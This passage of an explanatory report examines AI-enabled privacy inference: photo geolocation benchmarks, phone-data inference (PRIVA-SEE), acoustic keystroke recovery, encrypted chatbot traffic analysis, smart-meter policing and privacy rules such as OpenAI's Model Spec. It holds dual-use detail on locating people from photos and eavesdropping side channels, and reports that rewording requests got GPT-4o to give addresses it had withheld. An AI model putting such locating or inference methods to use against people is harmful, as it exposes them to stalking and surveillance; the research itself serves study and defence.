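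In the motion cases, the models could not read the numbers, which is a simpler explanation than the one Zhang and colleagues give, that the models trust users over sensors. The researchers developed a correction that weakens the influence of the user's false claim inside the model, and it raised accuracy on these cases from almost zero to between 22% and 28%. Guessing among four answers would score 25%, so the models seem to have had little to go on besides the claim. Describing the readings in words also helped, raising one model's accuracy from 4% to 15.5%.

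The researchers also pushed the models' internal calculations towards the right answer. This reversed 80% of the wrong choices, while pushes in random directions reversed none. This confirms that they had found the part of the calculation that selects the answer, but it doesn't show that the models had interpreted the readings correctly and then disregarded them.

Deferring to the user is often sensible, because people usually know whether they are sitting down. It can be dangerous in applications such as health monitoring, which use sensors because people can be wrong about their own condition. A system that appears to combine sensor readings with the user's account may only be repeating what the user said.

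### The o3 craze of April 2025

General-purpose models handle photographs much better than rows of numbers, because they learned from huge numbers of images and from text about the places in them. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason step by step about a picture. In ChatGPT, o3 could also zoom in on details and search the internet. Users soon found that o3 was good at working out where a photo was taken, and many began testing it on their own pictures.

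PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach that showed only sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and the model correctly guessed where her family was on holiday. Surfers told her that the shape of the waves, the slope and the sand all contained clues. PetaPixel also tried its own photos, and the model placed a courtyard photographed at night within a 12-minute walk of the right spot and correctly identified a ski slope in Fukushima, Japan.

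Stories like these are weak evidence of how often the method works, since people share surprising successes more than failures. The model may also have used information from outside the photo. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had to switch off ChatGPT's memory because it would otherwise use details from his earlier conversations. The ability was not entirely new, since the older GPT-4o often gave the same correct answer, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos*. Part of what changed that month was public awareness.

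OpenAI responded that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more useful for accessibility, research and finding places in emergencies. It said it had trained its models "to refuse requests for private or sensitive information" and not to identify private individuals in images, and that it acted against abuse. Piper objected that a stalker doesn't need to ask for anything that looks private. Asking where a beach is sounds harmless, but whether the answer is sensitive depends on who is standing on the beach and who is asking.

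### How close the guesses come

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with DoxBench, a set of 500 iPhone photos from six parts of California. The set includes selfies in public places, photos of private homes, and photos of a person at a home. In a few, the only useful clue is a reflection in a window or a car. The researchers took the photos themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

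The researchers asked 13 models "Where is it?" and compared their answers with those of 268 people recruited online, who could search the internet but had little experience of locating photos. The table gives each model's first guess. The last column uses a threshold from Californian privacy law, which treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,850 feet (564 metres).

| Who guessed | Photos answered | Median error | Within 564 metres (share of all photos) |
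|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37 km | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 31 km | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 16% | 3.4 km | 5% |

The best models were clearly better than the people they were compared with. They usually found the right part of the right city, while a typical person was off by the distance between neighbouring towns. But even Gemini placed only one photo in five within 564 metres, and its first guess was in the right street-sized area for only 32 of about 500 photos. A single photo was therefore much more likely to reveal someone's district than their address.

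The median errors can mislead because they count only the photos for which a model gave a usable address. GPT-4o's median error was 400 metres, but it answered only about one photo in eight, presumably the easiest ones. Across all the photos it did no better than people. Luo and colleagues also removed the most extreme misses before calculating the distances, which makes the models that sometimes guessed the wrong state look more accurate than they were.

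GPT-4o scored low in the table partly because it rarely answered, even for some photos it could locate. When the researchers reworded the request, it gave an address for about three-quarters of the photos it had previously left unanswered, and placed 12% of them within 564 metres.

The human comparison is also limited. Paid online workers have little reason to spend an hour on one picture, and the comparison did not include skilled players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street scenes. The study shows that someone with no special skill could do better by asking a model, but not that models outperform a determined expert.

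Photos of homes were harder to locate than selfies taken in public. The share located to within 564 metres was about 11 percentage points lower for homes without a person in the picture, and about three points lower still for homes with one. Reflections were the hardest, although o3 once identified Los Angeles's Century City district from buildings reflected in a self-driving car's sensor.

Besides street signs and number plates, the models often used clues that people wouldn't think to hide, such as architecture, plants, light and the design of rubbish bins. In one test, o3 named the church in a photo from Suzhou, China. After the researchers covered a distinctive steel cross, o3 could name only the city. In photos with several good clues, hiding one made little difference.

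*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) also tested models, using 300 street scenes from large cities around the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of them within one kilometre of the true location and 82% within 25 kilometres. The scenes were easier to locate than most personal photos because each was a panorama showing the view in every direction. They also came from Google Street View, so similar images may have been in the training data.

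Gemini's average error was 141 kilometres, even though about half of its guesses were within roughly a kilometre. Zhang and Cheng think the models depend on one decisive clue, such as the name of a station. Without one, they use something like "Spanish colonial architecture", which fits both Lima and Madrid. A wrong guess can therefore be on the wrong side of an ocean, and its explanation may be as convincing as the one for a correct guess.

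The newest model in these photo tests is GPT-5, from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

### What tools add

An AI agent can zoom in, search the web and look for matching pictures before it answers. Luo and colleagues gave the web version of o3, which has these tools, about 30 photos that the plain version had misplaced by more than 30 kilometres or failed to place. The median error fell from 64 to 27 kilometres, and the number of photos placed in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine. Because they had picked photos on which o3 did badly, a second attempt without the tools might also have produced some of the improvement.

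A fairer comparison used 50 street scenes from across the United States. With tools, o3 placed 34% of them within 564 metres of their true location, compared with 16% without, and its median error fell from 6.4 to 1.1 kilometres. But these scenes came from Google Maps, and a picture that is already online is easier to match by searching than an unpublished photo.

The benefit was much smaller in *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its agent first estimates how hard it is to tell where a photo was taken, then chooses among several methods, including asking the model directly, cropping the photo to promising details and searching the web for similar images. If the answer is incomplete or poorly supported, the agent tries another method.

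They tested it on 1,000 photos from the sharing site Flickr, many of which have few geographic clues. The table combines their results across the five levels of difficulty.

| Result on 1,000 Flickr photos | o3 alone | o3 as GEO-Detective |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country | 52% | 54% |
| Correct city | 28% | 30% |
| Answered "unknown" | 36% | 23% |

The agent gave a location for about 125 more photos than o3 alone but got only about 21 more countries right, so most of the additional answers must have been wrong. *GEO-Detective* presents the fall in "unknown" answers as a greater risk to privacy, which is true for the people the agent locates correctly. For the others, the agent replaced "unknown" with a false location, which could send a stalker or an investigator to the wrong town.

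Individual tools help when a photo contains something worth looking up, but they can also lower accuracy. On photos of moderate difficulty, adding image search to o3 cut the share of photos it placed in the correct country from 60% to 51%, because the search returned similar-looking places elsewhere. On difficult photos, it raised the share from 36% to 38%.

The agent was also tested on the DoxBench photos, where it sometimes did worse than the plain models, for example when British decorations on a rural American house misled it towards Europe. All the models usually got the country and state right, but they typically named the correct city less than 24% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that o3 identified the right metropolitan area for 99% of the photos it answered. The results probably differ because a metropolitan area such as Los Angeles contains dozens of separate cities, so a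 guess that is only five kilometres out can still name the wrong one.

### What a phone's records reveal

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) examined what a company could infer from several kinds of phone records together. They built an app called PRIVA-SEE and paid 465 adults in the United States to install it on their own phones. Participants had to give the app access to their photos, contacts, calendar and location, as well as reminders on iPhones. Popular social media apps commonly ask for the same permissions.

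The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location but not its location history, and only ten photos. It chose photos that seemed likely to be revealing, such as screenshots. Two open models from Meta then analysed the data on a university's computers. Llama 3.3 70B processed the text and location data, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B processed the photos. Neither was among the strongest models available in 2026. The whole process took less than three minutes per person on average.

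The researchers instructed the models to look for sensitive matters, such as politics, relationships, medical diagnoses and habits. A model then picked the five inferences about each person that seemed most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants rated each of these five.

| How participants rated the inference | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely accurate | 48.8% |
| Partly accurate | 16.7% |
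| Neither | 3.6% |
| Partly inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Very inaccurate | 17.8% |

Participants judged about two-thirds of the inferences at least partly accurate and 30.9% inaccurate to some degree. The most common subjects were location (24.7%), finances (17.4%) and relationships (11.3%). Medical conditions accounted for 8.5%, religion for 4.5%, mental health for 2.6%, politics for 2.4% and sexual orientation for 1.4%.

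Some of the accurate inferences were very personal. The system inferred that one participant had a history of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took Concerta, a drug for the condition, and that another had had problems with birth control and was looking for alternatives. In other cases it suggested a pregnancy, based on an ultrasound appointment in the calendar, and membership of the Mormon church, based on the names of organisations in the contact list.

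In some cases the model read a fact more than it inferred one. PRIVA-SEE reported one person's car insurance policy number, which must have appeared somewhere in their records. An app with access to a photo of a document has always been able to copy the text. A general-purpose model can also find the important line among thousands of records without anyone specifying in advance what to look for.

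### How to read the 48.8%

PRIVA-SEE chose what to make claims about and showed only its five most promising claims, so this figure does not measure its chance of discovering a particular fact about a particular person. If an employer wanted to know whether each of those 465 people had depression, the models would have had no evidence about many of them, and the results could be far worse.

Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study in which data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, were right 24.4% of the time about people's gender and age group. The comparison favours PRIVA-SEE because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everyone, while PRIVA-SEE could pick the question.

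Vague statements also get good ratings. One inference described a participant as a homeowner in a suburb with a moderate to high income, "likely with dependents", which fits millions of Americans. Nearly a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", which makes them harder to get wrong. The researchers could have measured how much the phone data contributed by also showing participants inferences about strangers. If participants had rated 30% of those as accurate, the 48.8% would be much less impressive.

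The participants were also the only people who judged whether the system's inferences were correct. They know more about their own lives than any database contains, but some might deny embarrassing truths or accept flattering mistakes. One participant was happy that the system had made their career seem more prestigious than it was.

On the other hand, the researchers describe their accuracy as a lower bound, because a large company would have better models, more computing power, years of location history and far more than ten photos. Such a company could plausibly find out more, but it's less certain that a larger share of its claims would be right, because more data also give a model more chances to draw unsupported conclusions.

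A third of the mistakes that participants described were wrong assumptions about income. The models tended to assume that people in prosperous areas were prosperous themselves, and this sample was unusually poor. In it, 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population. Another 19% of mistakes involved the wrong time, such as treating a former activity as a current one, and 12% attached a fact to the wrong person. In one case, the system saw photos of someone beside a horse and concluded that the participant owned or rode one, but the person in the photos was the participant's daughter.

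Ungrounded inferences are conclusions that go beyond what the data support. They can be hard to spot because the reasoning sounds sensible. PRIVA-SEE inferred that one person was probably a Democrat because of how the neighbourhood voted, and that they might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community because the area had a reputation for inclusivity. The first inference is a guess from local averages, and the second has even less support.

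The study also exposed people who had not agreed to take part. About a tenth of the inferences concerned the participant's family or relationships, and 2.2% concerned a child. One participant was uneasy about a correct inference that connected them to addiction recovery, because it might reveal which of their friends were in recovery. Those friends had no say in whether the app could read the participant's calendar or contact list.

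Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the very inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference made them uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was private. People who disliked inaccurate inferences sometimes worried about what would happen if somebody believed the errors. One participant, whose income the system had overestimated, did not want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake.

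By the end of the study, participants were less willing to share each of the four kinds of data the survey asked about, and their willingness fell most for photos. About half said they would handle permissions differently, and 28% said they would not. They answered minutes after seeing what the system had inferred, in a study that was clearly about privacy, so it is unclear how many later changed their settings. Radway and colleagues argue that consent screens should warn people about what an app could infer, as well as what it could read.

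## Do the published accuracies hold outside the laboratory?

Most of the accuracies given so far come from tests in which the researchers chose the devices, the people and the possible answers, none of which an eavesdropper in a café chooses. Whether a figure is still informative in that setting depends largely on how the researchers designed the test.

### What the score counts

The chance level is the score that guessing would get, and it rises when some answers are more common than others. About one character in six of ordinary English text is a space, so a program that always answers "space" is right about 17% of the time without using any audio. A model that recognises keystrokes in prose has to beat that figure, not just the 1% expected from a random pick among about 94 printable characters.

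A closed set of answers also makes a test easier. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used the size and timing of encrypted data to infer what kind of request someone had sent to an AI model. Their classifier chose the right category out of six 76.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. But every request in the test belonged to one of the six categories, such as summarising or writing code. The classifier would have put a request for a recipe in one of them too, and the score does not reflect such errors. In an open set, a classifier can receive requests that fit none of its categories, so it needs a way to answer "none of these". Each category also contained only ten different requests, which the researchers sent 100 times to each AI model, so the classifier may partly have recognised individual requests.

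For recovered text, the character error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the original. It is usually much lower than the word error rate used for speech, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error.

### Keyboards the model has never heard

The simplest way to test a model is to shuffle all the recordings and hold some back from training. If the recordings come from several keyboards, the shuffle puts keystrokes from every keyboard into both the training data and the test data. The test then measures accuracy on familiar keyboards, but an eavesdropper will usually face a new one. This kind of difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called domain shift. In a thesis, Maurya argues that random splits inflate results because they leave out this shift, and recommends holding back whole keyboards,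 people, places or recording devices.

To measure it, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, collected a dataset called HEAR. They recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards, in places ranging from libraries to cafés, using a separate microphone, the laptop's own microphone and internet calls. They then trained several models on recordings from some of the keyboards and tested them on recordings from the others.

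| Model | Correct keys, familiar keyboards | Correct keys, new keyboards | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (spectrograms) | 88.5% | 47.9% | 40.6 |
| CoAtNet-S (spectrograms) | 90.7% | 49.6% | 41.1 |
| wav2vec2 (sound) | 92.4% | 51.8% | 40.6 |
| ECAPA-TDNN (sound) | 95.3% | 58.1% | 37.2 |
| Best combination of ECAPA-TDNN and CoAtNet-S | 97.3% | 66.2% | 31.1 |
| DECKER | 98.9% | 81.3% | 17.6 |

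The first four are strong general-purpose models for sound or images, and each lost about forty points. A keystroke recording combines the click of the key with the resonance of the laptop's case, the response of the microphone and the echo of the room. During training, a model can use anything that helps it predict the key, including how the E key sounds on one particular laptop, so it makes more mistakes on a different one.

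DECKER trains the model to recognise keys regardless of the keyboard. It filters each recording to remove the keyboard's effect on the sound, and during training it also randomly distorts the sound to imitate unrecorded laptops. A second model learns to identify the keyboard from the first model's internal representation of a keystroke, and the first model is trained to make this harder. Training also makes the representations of the same key on different keyboards more similar.

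A program could identify the keyboard from these representations 94.2% of the time without the filter and 21.7% of the time with it. Guessing among 37 keyboards would be right about 3% of the time, so the filtered representations probably still contained some information about the keyboard.

The filter seems to matter most, since removing it cut accuracy on new keyboards from 81.3% to 63.7%. But a simpler version whose only addition was the second model scored 71.6%. The parts evidently affect one another, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes alone.

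Maurya's thesis gives results for other kinds of change as well.

| What changed between training and test | Best combined model | DECKER | Right key among DECKER's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 66.2% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Person | 66.9% | 82.7% | 96.2% |
| Place, from quieter rooms to cafés and outdoors | 61.7% | 78.9% | 94.1% |
| Recording device, from laptop to smartphone or internet call | Not given | 74.6% | 91.8% |

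With 37 keyboards for 53 people, a new person probably often came with a new keyboard, so the second row may largely repeat the first. For a stranger in a café, the keyboard, typing style, room and microphone position would all be new, and accuracy could be lower than in any single row. Changes in the set-up had similar effects in the speech experiments, where *Speechless* found no response to live voices and Mic-E-Mouse lost most of its accuracy at lower volume.

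### How much text remained recoverable

At 81.3% accuracy per key, and assuming errors are independent, an eavesdropper would get about 36% of five-letter words and 19% of eight-character passwords entirely right. The correct key was nearly always among the top five, which gives a language model good candidates for correcting errors. Maurya and colleagues report the Levenshtein measure as a distance, where 0 means an exact match. Converted to the score used earlier, their results average about 0.88 before correction by GPT-4 and 0.96 after. An unfamiliar keyboard therefore protects less than the older models' results suggest.

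The sentence results need more caution. Everyone typed the same paragraph, which opens with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and continues with another well-known sentence that uses every letter. Both appear many times in GPT-4's training data, so it could complete them from fragments that would not be enough to complete a private email.

The share of perfect sentences before any correction, the 42.6% mentioned earlier, is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy per key. If 81.3% of characters are right and the errors are independent, fewer than one 40-character sentence in a thousand should be perfect. The errors may have clustered, with some keyboards almost fully readable and others almost unreadable, or the sentence score may measure something different. The published tables give only averages, which can't be used to tell which explanation is right, so the figures per key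 are safer to rely on.

The researchers also made the task easier by using a log of when each key was pressed to cut the recording into keystrokes. An eavesdropper would have to find the keystrokes by ear or with software. Moving the cuts by up to 30 milliseconds lowered accuracy on new keyboards to 69.6%, and adding five false keystrokes per hundred lowered it to 71.2%. The experiment did not simulate missed keystrokes.

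Maurya's thesis tests several systems on continuous call recordings in which the keystrokes aren't marked. WavLM, a speech model, had the lowest character error rate under familiar conditions, at 12.9%, but its rate rose to 44.1% with new keyboards and call channels. EvFlow-CTSSM, a system designed for the task, started at 16.4% and rose only to 27.5%. The system with the better laboratory score therefore did worse under the new conditions. Even at 27.5%, only about one five-letter word in five would be free of errors, though a language model could repair some of the rest.

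### When the trait is rare

Suppose 1% of people have a certain medical condition, and a model that analyses phone data gives the right answer 95% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. Applied to 10,000 people, it would produce these results:

| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Model says no | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
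| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 people the model flags, or about 16%, have the condition. The model wrongly flags only a small share of healthy people, but there are so many healthy people that false alarms outnumber correct ones by five to one. The 1% is the base rate, meaning how common the trait is before anyone looks at evidence about a particular person.

Two other measures describe this situation better than accuracy does:

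precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms

recall = correct alarms ÷ all people who have the trait

Here precision is 16% and recall is 95%. Accuracy is also 95%, but a program that labelled everyone "no" would be 99% accurate without identifying anyone. Participants' ratings in PRIVA-SEE resemble precision, and the study did not measure recall.

Precision falls further as the trait gets rarer. If one person in 10,000 has it, about one in 530 of the same model's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the model could falsely flag only about one in 10,000 people without the trait.

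In the original example, a second positive result for the same person would raise the probability from 16% to 78% if the two tests' errors were independent. But errors in repeated readings from one sensor are often related. A household whose medical equipment uses a lot of electricity will look unusual every month, so later alarms add little information to the first.

### One conversation in 10,000

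Few of the studies described so far tested their methods on rare targets. Whisper Leak, a Microsoft project, did so for chatbot conversations. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as they generate it. Encryption hides the words but adds a fixed amount to the length of each piece, so the size still reveals how much text the piece contains. An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the size and timing of every piece. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, Weiss and colleagues had already used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

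McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether a classifier could pick out conversations on one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question on this topic with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 AI models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising questions from its training data.

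They then estimated the results for a network on which only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. They reported precision at several levels of recall rather than accuracy, because a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on such a network. An eavesdropper can make the classifier stricter, so that it raises fewer false alarms but also misses more targets. The table shows four of the 28 AI models. The overall score averages precision across all levels of recall, on test data in which the target topic was about as common as everything else.

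| AI model | Overall score | Precision when finding 5% of targets | 20% of targets | 50% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, on Microsoft's service | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the estimated precision was 100% when the classifier found up to a fifth of the target conversations. For eight of those, it stayed at 100% when the classifier found half. Finding a fifth might be enough for a government looking for people who ask about a banned subject, particularly if it could watch the same people for months. But a high overall score can be misleading. In the third row, the classifier scores 93.4%, but more than 98% of its alarms would be false when it found a fifth of the targets.

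The 100% figures are also less certain than they look. The test data did not contain 10,000 background conversations for every target, so the researchers calculated the precision at that ratio from the measured error rates. Their results show a precision of 10.5% for four AI models, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,300 background conversations, a fifth of those collected, would produce. A precision of 100% would then mean that the classifier raised no false alarms among those 2,300.

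Given that result, the true rate could still be as high as one false alarm in about 800 conversations. With 10,000 background conversations for every target, that rate would produce about 13 false alarms per target, and precision at 50% recall would be about 4%. The true precision could therefore be anywhere between 4% and 100%. McDonald and Bar Or describe these numbers as projections and advise interpreting them conservatively. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same work, includes that caveat but concludes that the results strongly suggest "a practical threat".

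The background questions were probably easier to rule out than real traffic. They were single questions on unrelated subjects, so the classifier rarely had to distinguish money laundering from tax evasion or bank fraud, and it was never tested on long documents or extended chats. On the other hand, the classifiers kept improving as the researchers collected more data, and several conversations from one person would give an eavesdropper more evidence.

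After McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add filler of random length to each piece of a reply. In a new test on Microsoft's service, the filler lowered the overall score for GPT-4o-mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers no longer consider the remaining risk practical with current methods. That is plausible despite the small drop, because a score of about 93% in the table came with very low precision when the eavesdropper tried to find more than a few of the targets.

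### Has anyone used these methods?

There is little public evidence that anyone uses these methods outside research. McDonald and Bar Or name governments and internet providers as possible eavesdroppers, and Maurya and colleagues imagine one at the next café table, but neither paper cites an actual case. MI5 eavesdropped on cipher machines and AppsFlyer matched devices by their sensor data, but neither case is evidence that anyone now recovers speech or typed text from the sensors of ordinary phones and laptops.

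For more than a decade, the public utility in Sacramento, California, worked with the police to search household smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represents the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the programme. The search covered 650,000 customers and produced over 33,000 tips (AsAmNews, *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows*, 2025). The utility argued that the law required it to provide the data when the police asked, but the court ruled that the programme violated a state privacy law.

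The utility used a crude method, looking for homes whose electricity use exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 and fell steadily afterwards, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). The utility's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. The magazine Reason reports that police often found fish tanks, medical devices and people mining cryptocurrency.

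The base rate makes many false alarms almost inevitable. If every tip concerned a different household, the police received tips about 5% of customers. Even if one customer in a hundred had been growing illegal amounts of cannabis, at most about a fifth of the tips could have been right. One plaintiff used a lot of electricity because of medical equipment. EFF says a search found nothing, but in 2020 two deputies came back, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him.

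The lack of other confirmed cases may mean that the methods are impractical. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, analysing encrypted traffic requires access to the network path and models trained for each provider, and the result is only probable and doesn't identify the user. Recovering typing from sound requires a microphone near the victim and a model that works on an unfamiliar keyboard. A criminal who wants passwords can instead send a fake login page to thousands of people and receive the exact text. The Sacramento case also fits this explanation, since the utility had detailed data on 650,000 customers but relied on a simple threshold.

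But successful eavesdropping might also go undetected. A microphone in a bag leaves no trace on the victim's laptop, and when a thief logs in with the right password, the bank can't tell how the thief got it. Wright's memoir described MI5's operation 31 years later. In Sacramento, the utility at first denied sharing the flagged man's data.

The lack of reported cases is better evidence against widespread crime than against targeted spying. If many criminals used such a method, there would be many victims, and investigators would eventually seize and examine the software. An intelligence service that listened to a dozen people's keyboards could keep it secret for decades. A company that analysed stored sensor readings on its own servers could do the same, unless an employee or a court revealed it.

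## What should an AI agent infer, use and disclose?

An AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as files, sensors and messages, usually receives data from the person it works for, whereas an eavesdropper has to get hold of data that nobody meant to share. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), for example, describes dots as always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. If someone connects a calendar, a thermostat and an email account so that an agent can plan a holiday, they also give it good evidence of when they are ill, who they live with and when their home is empty.

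### Five separate acts

An agent can receive data, draw a conclusion from them, act on the conclusion, store it and tell someone. For example, an agent that runs a home's heating might receive readings from motion detectors, conclude that nobody is in, turn the heating down, record that the house is usually empty on Thursdays, and ask a delivery company to avoid that day because nobody will be there. Most owners would want the first three steps. But the record could help a burglar who got into the account, and in messaging the company the agent tells a stranger when the house is empty.

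Inference, use and disclosure are harder to supervise in an agent than in a chatbot. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of research on agents and privacy, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that developers could once protect privacy at a single place, the chatbot's final answer. An agent can also leak information through its search queries, the details it passes to tools, its messages to other agents and its memory. If an agent infers that its user may have a thyroid condition and looks up the symptoms online, it discloses that inference to the search company, even if its reply never mentions an illness.

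Storing a conclusion also differs from storing what somebody said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to help her write an email requesting sick leave. The system can remember her request as a fact, but anything it concludes about her health or her relationship with her manager is its own inference. If it stores that inference without the evidence, nobody can later tell whether she said it or a model guessed it.

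### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a theory in which privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an infection with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. One more person learns of the infection in either case, so the number of people who know doesn't explain the difference.

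The theory describes each flow by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the terms of transfer. In the Sacramento case, the utility was the sender, the police were the recipient and the customers were the subjects. The information was household electricity use, which the utility collected to supply and bill its customers. Changing one element can change whether a flow is acceptable. Few people would object if the utility sent a customer their own readings, or gave the police one household's readings under a warrant.

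Inference is hard to fit into this scheme. When a model infers illness from meter readings, no information passes between people, but the type of information changes from electricity use to health. A household that agreed to share its readings did not agree to share its medical history. Someone applying the theory carefully would treat the conclusion as new information and ask again who may have it and on what terms.

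Some privacy researchers object that work on language models applies Nissenbaum's theory loosely. A test might ask a model how sensitive a fact is without specifying who would receive it, although under the theory, no fact is private in every setting. Researchers may also treat whatever most people expect as the norm. But a widespread practice can still be wrong, and Nissenbaum also judges a norm by whether it serves the purpose of its setting, as medical confidentiality does by letting patients speak freely.

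Defenders can answer that a simplified version still catches problems that a search for names and phone numbers would miss. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which models judged privacy more accurately when they had to reason through the elements explicitly. Their own software gave each inference a single sensitivity score based on the type of information, the social setting, the likely norms and the possible harm, but not on a particular recipient. They used the score only to choose which inferences people should review, and then asked those people about different recipients. That shortcut is reasonable for research, but an agent that used the same score to decide what to send to an employer would ignore the recipient, the element that matters most.

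### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it. Under the privacy rule in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), models should not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is available online. Whether information is private depends partly on context. For example, a model can give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number.

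This rule covers disclosure, and its examples all involve looking up or collecting contact details and similar records. It does not mention inference. A home address is just as private when a model works it out from a photo, so a sensible reading of the rule would cover inferred addresses too. Another passage allows a model to reformat a list of names and phone numbers that the user supplies, but not to "create or infer missing parts" of restricted content, which includes sensitive personal data.

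Other rules cover what an agent does with the data. The agent and the user must agree on a scope that includes which data the agent may access, and the agent must stay within it even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI counts a web request that contains sensitive data as a side effect to minimise. In its example, a user asks about a tax credit, and a website offers an instant check through a link that includes the user's social security number and income. An agent that opened the link would disclose both without writing a message to anyone.

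The October 2025 version also has a rule for live video. The model should speak up if the camera shows something that could cause the user imminent injury or death, for example by warning someone working under unstable scaffolding. If a cook steps away from a lit stove, the model should stay silent until dark smoke appears, then mention the pan. The rule therefore lets a model watch for danger without commenting on everything it notices. It doesn't address what the model should do if the same video suggests that the cook is pregnant or has been drinking.

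OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the privacy rule in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the guidance also covers context from tools.

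Sensor readings would normally reach an agent through a tool, so this guidance probably applies to them. But its stated aim is to help a model understand what people want, which is a separate question from whether the model should infer their health or movements. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

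OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, separates two kinds of conclusion about a speaker. An ungrounded inference is one that the audio alone could not establish, such as the speaker's intelligence, religion, occupation or criminal history. A sensitive trait attribution is one that the audio could plausibly support, such as the speaker's accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge its answers about sensitive traits, for example by saying that someone sounds as if they have a British accent.

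The trained model responded correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an early version. The 84% figure combines requests the model should refuse with requests it should answer, so it's unclear whether the remaining errors were unfounded guesses or needless refusals. OpenAI reported the two separately for requests to identify a speaker by voice. The model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused and answered 83% of those it should have answered, such as requests to name the source of a famous quotation.

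The distinction works less well for an agent with several sources of data. A voice can't establish someone's religion, but a calendar full of church meetings might. The agent could then have good support for the conclusion but no reason to draw it, so it needs to check for both.

### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to review what a model could infer from their conversations. The researchers' software extracted facts from each person's chat history and drew conclusions about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each participant rated about 12 conclusions, for a total of 215 ratings. They chose half of these conclusions, and the other half were the ones the software had rated most sensitive.

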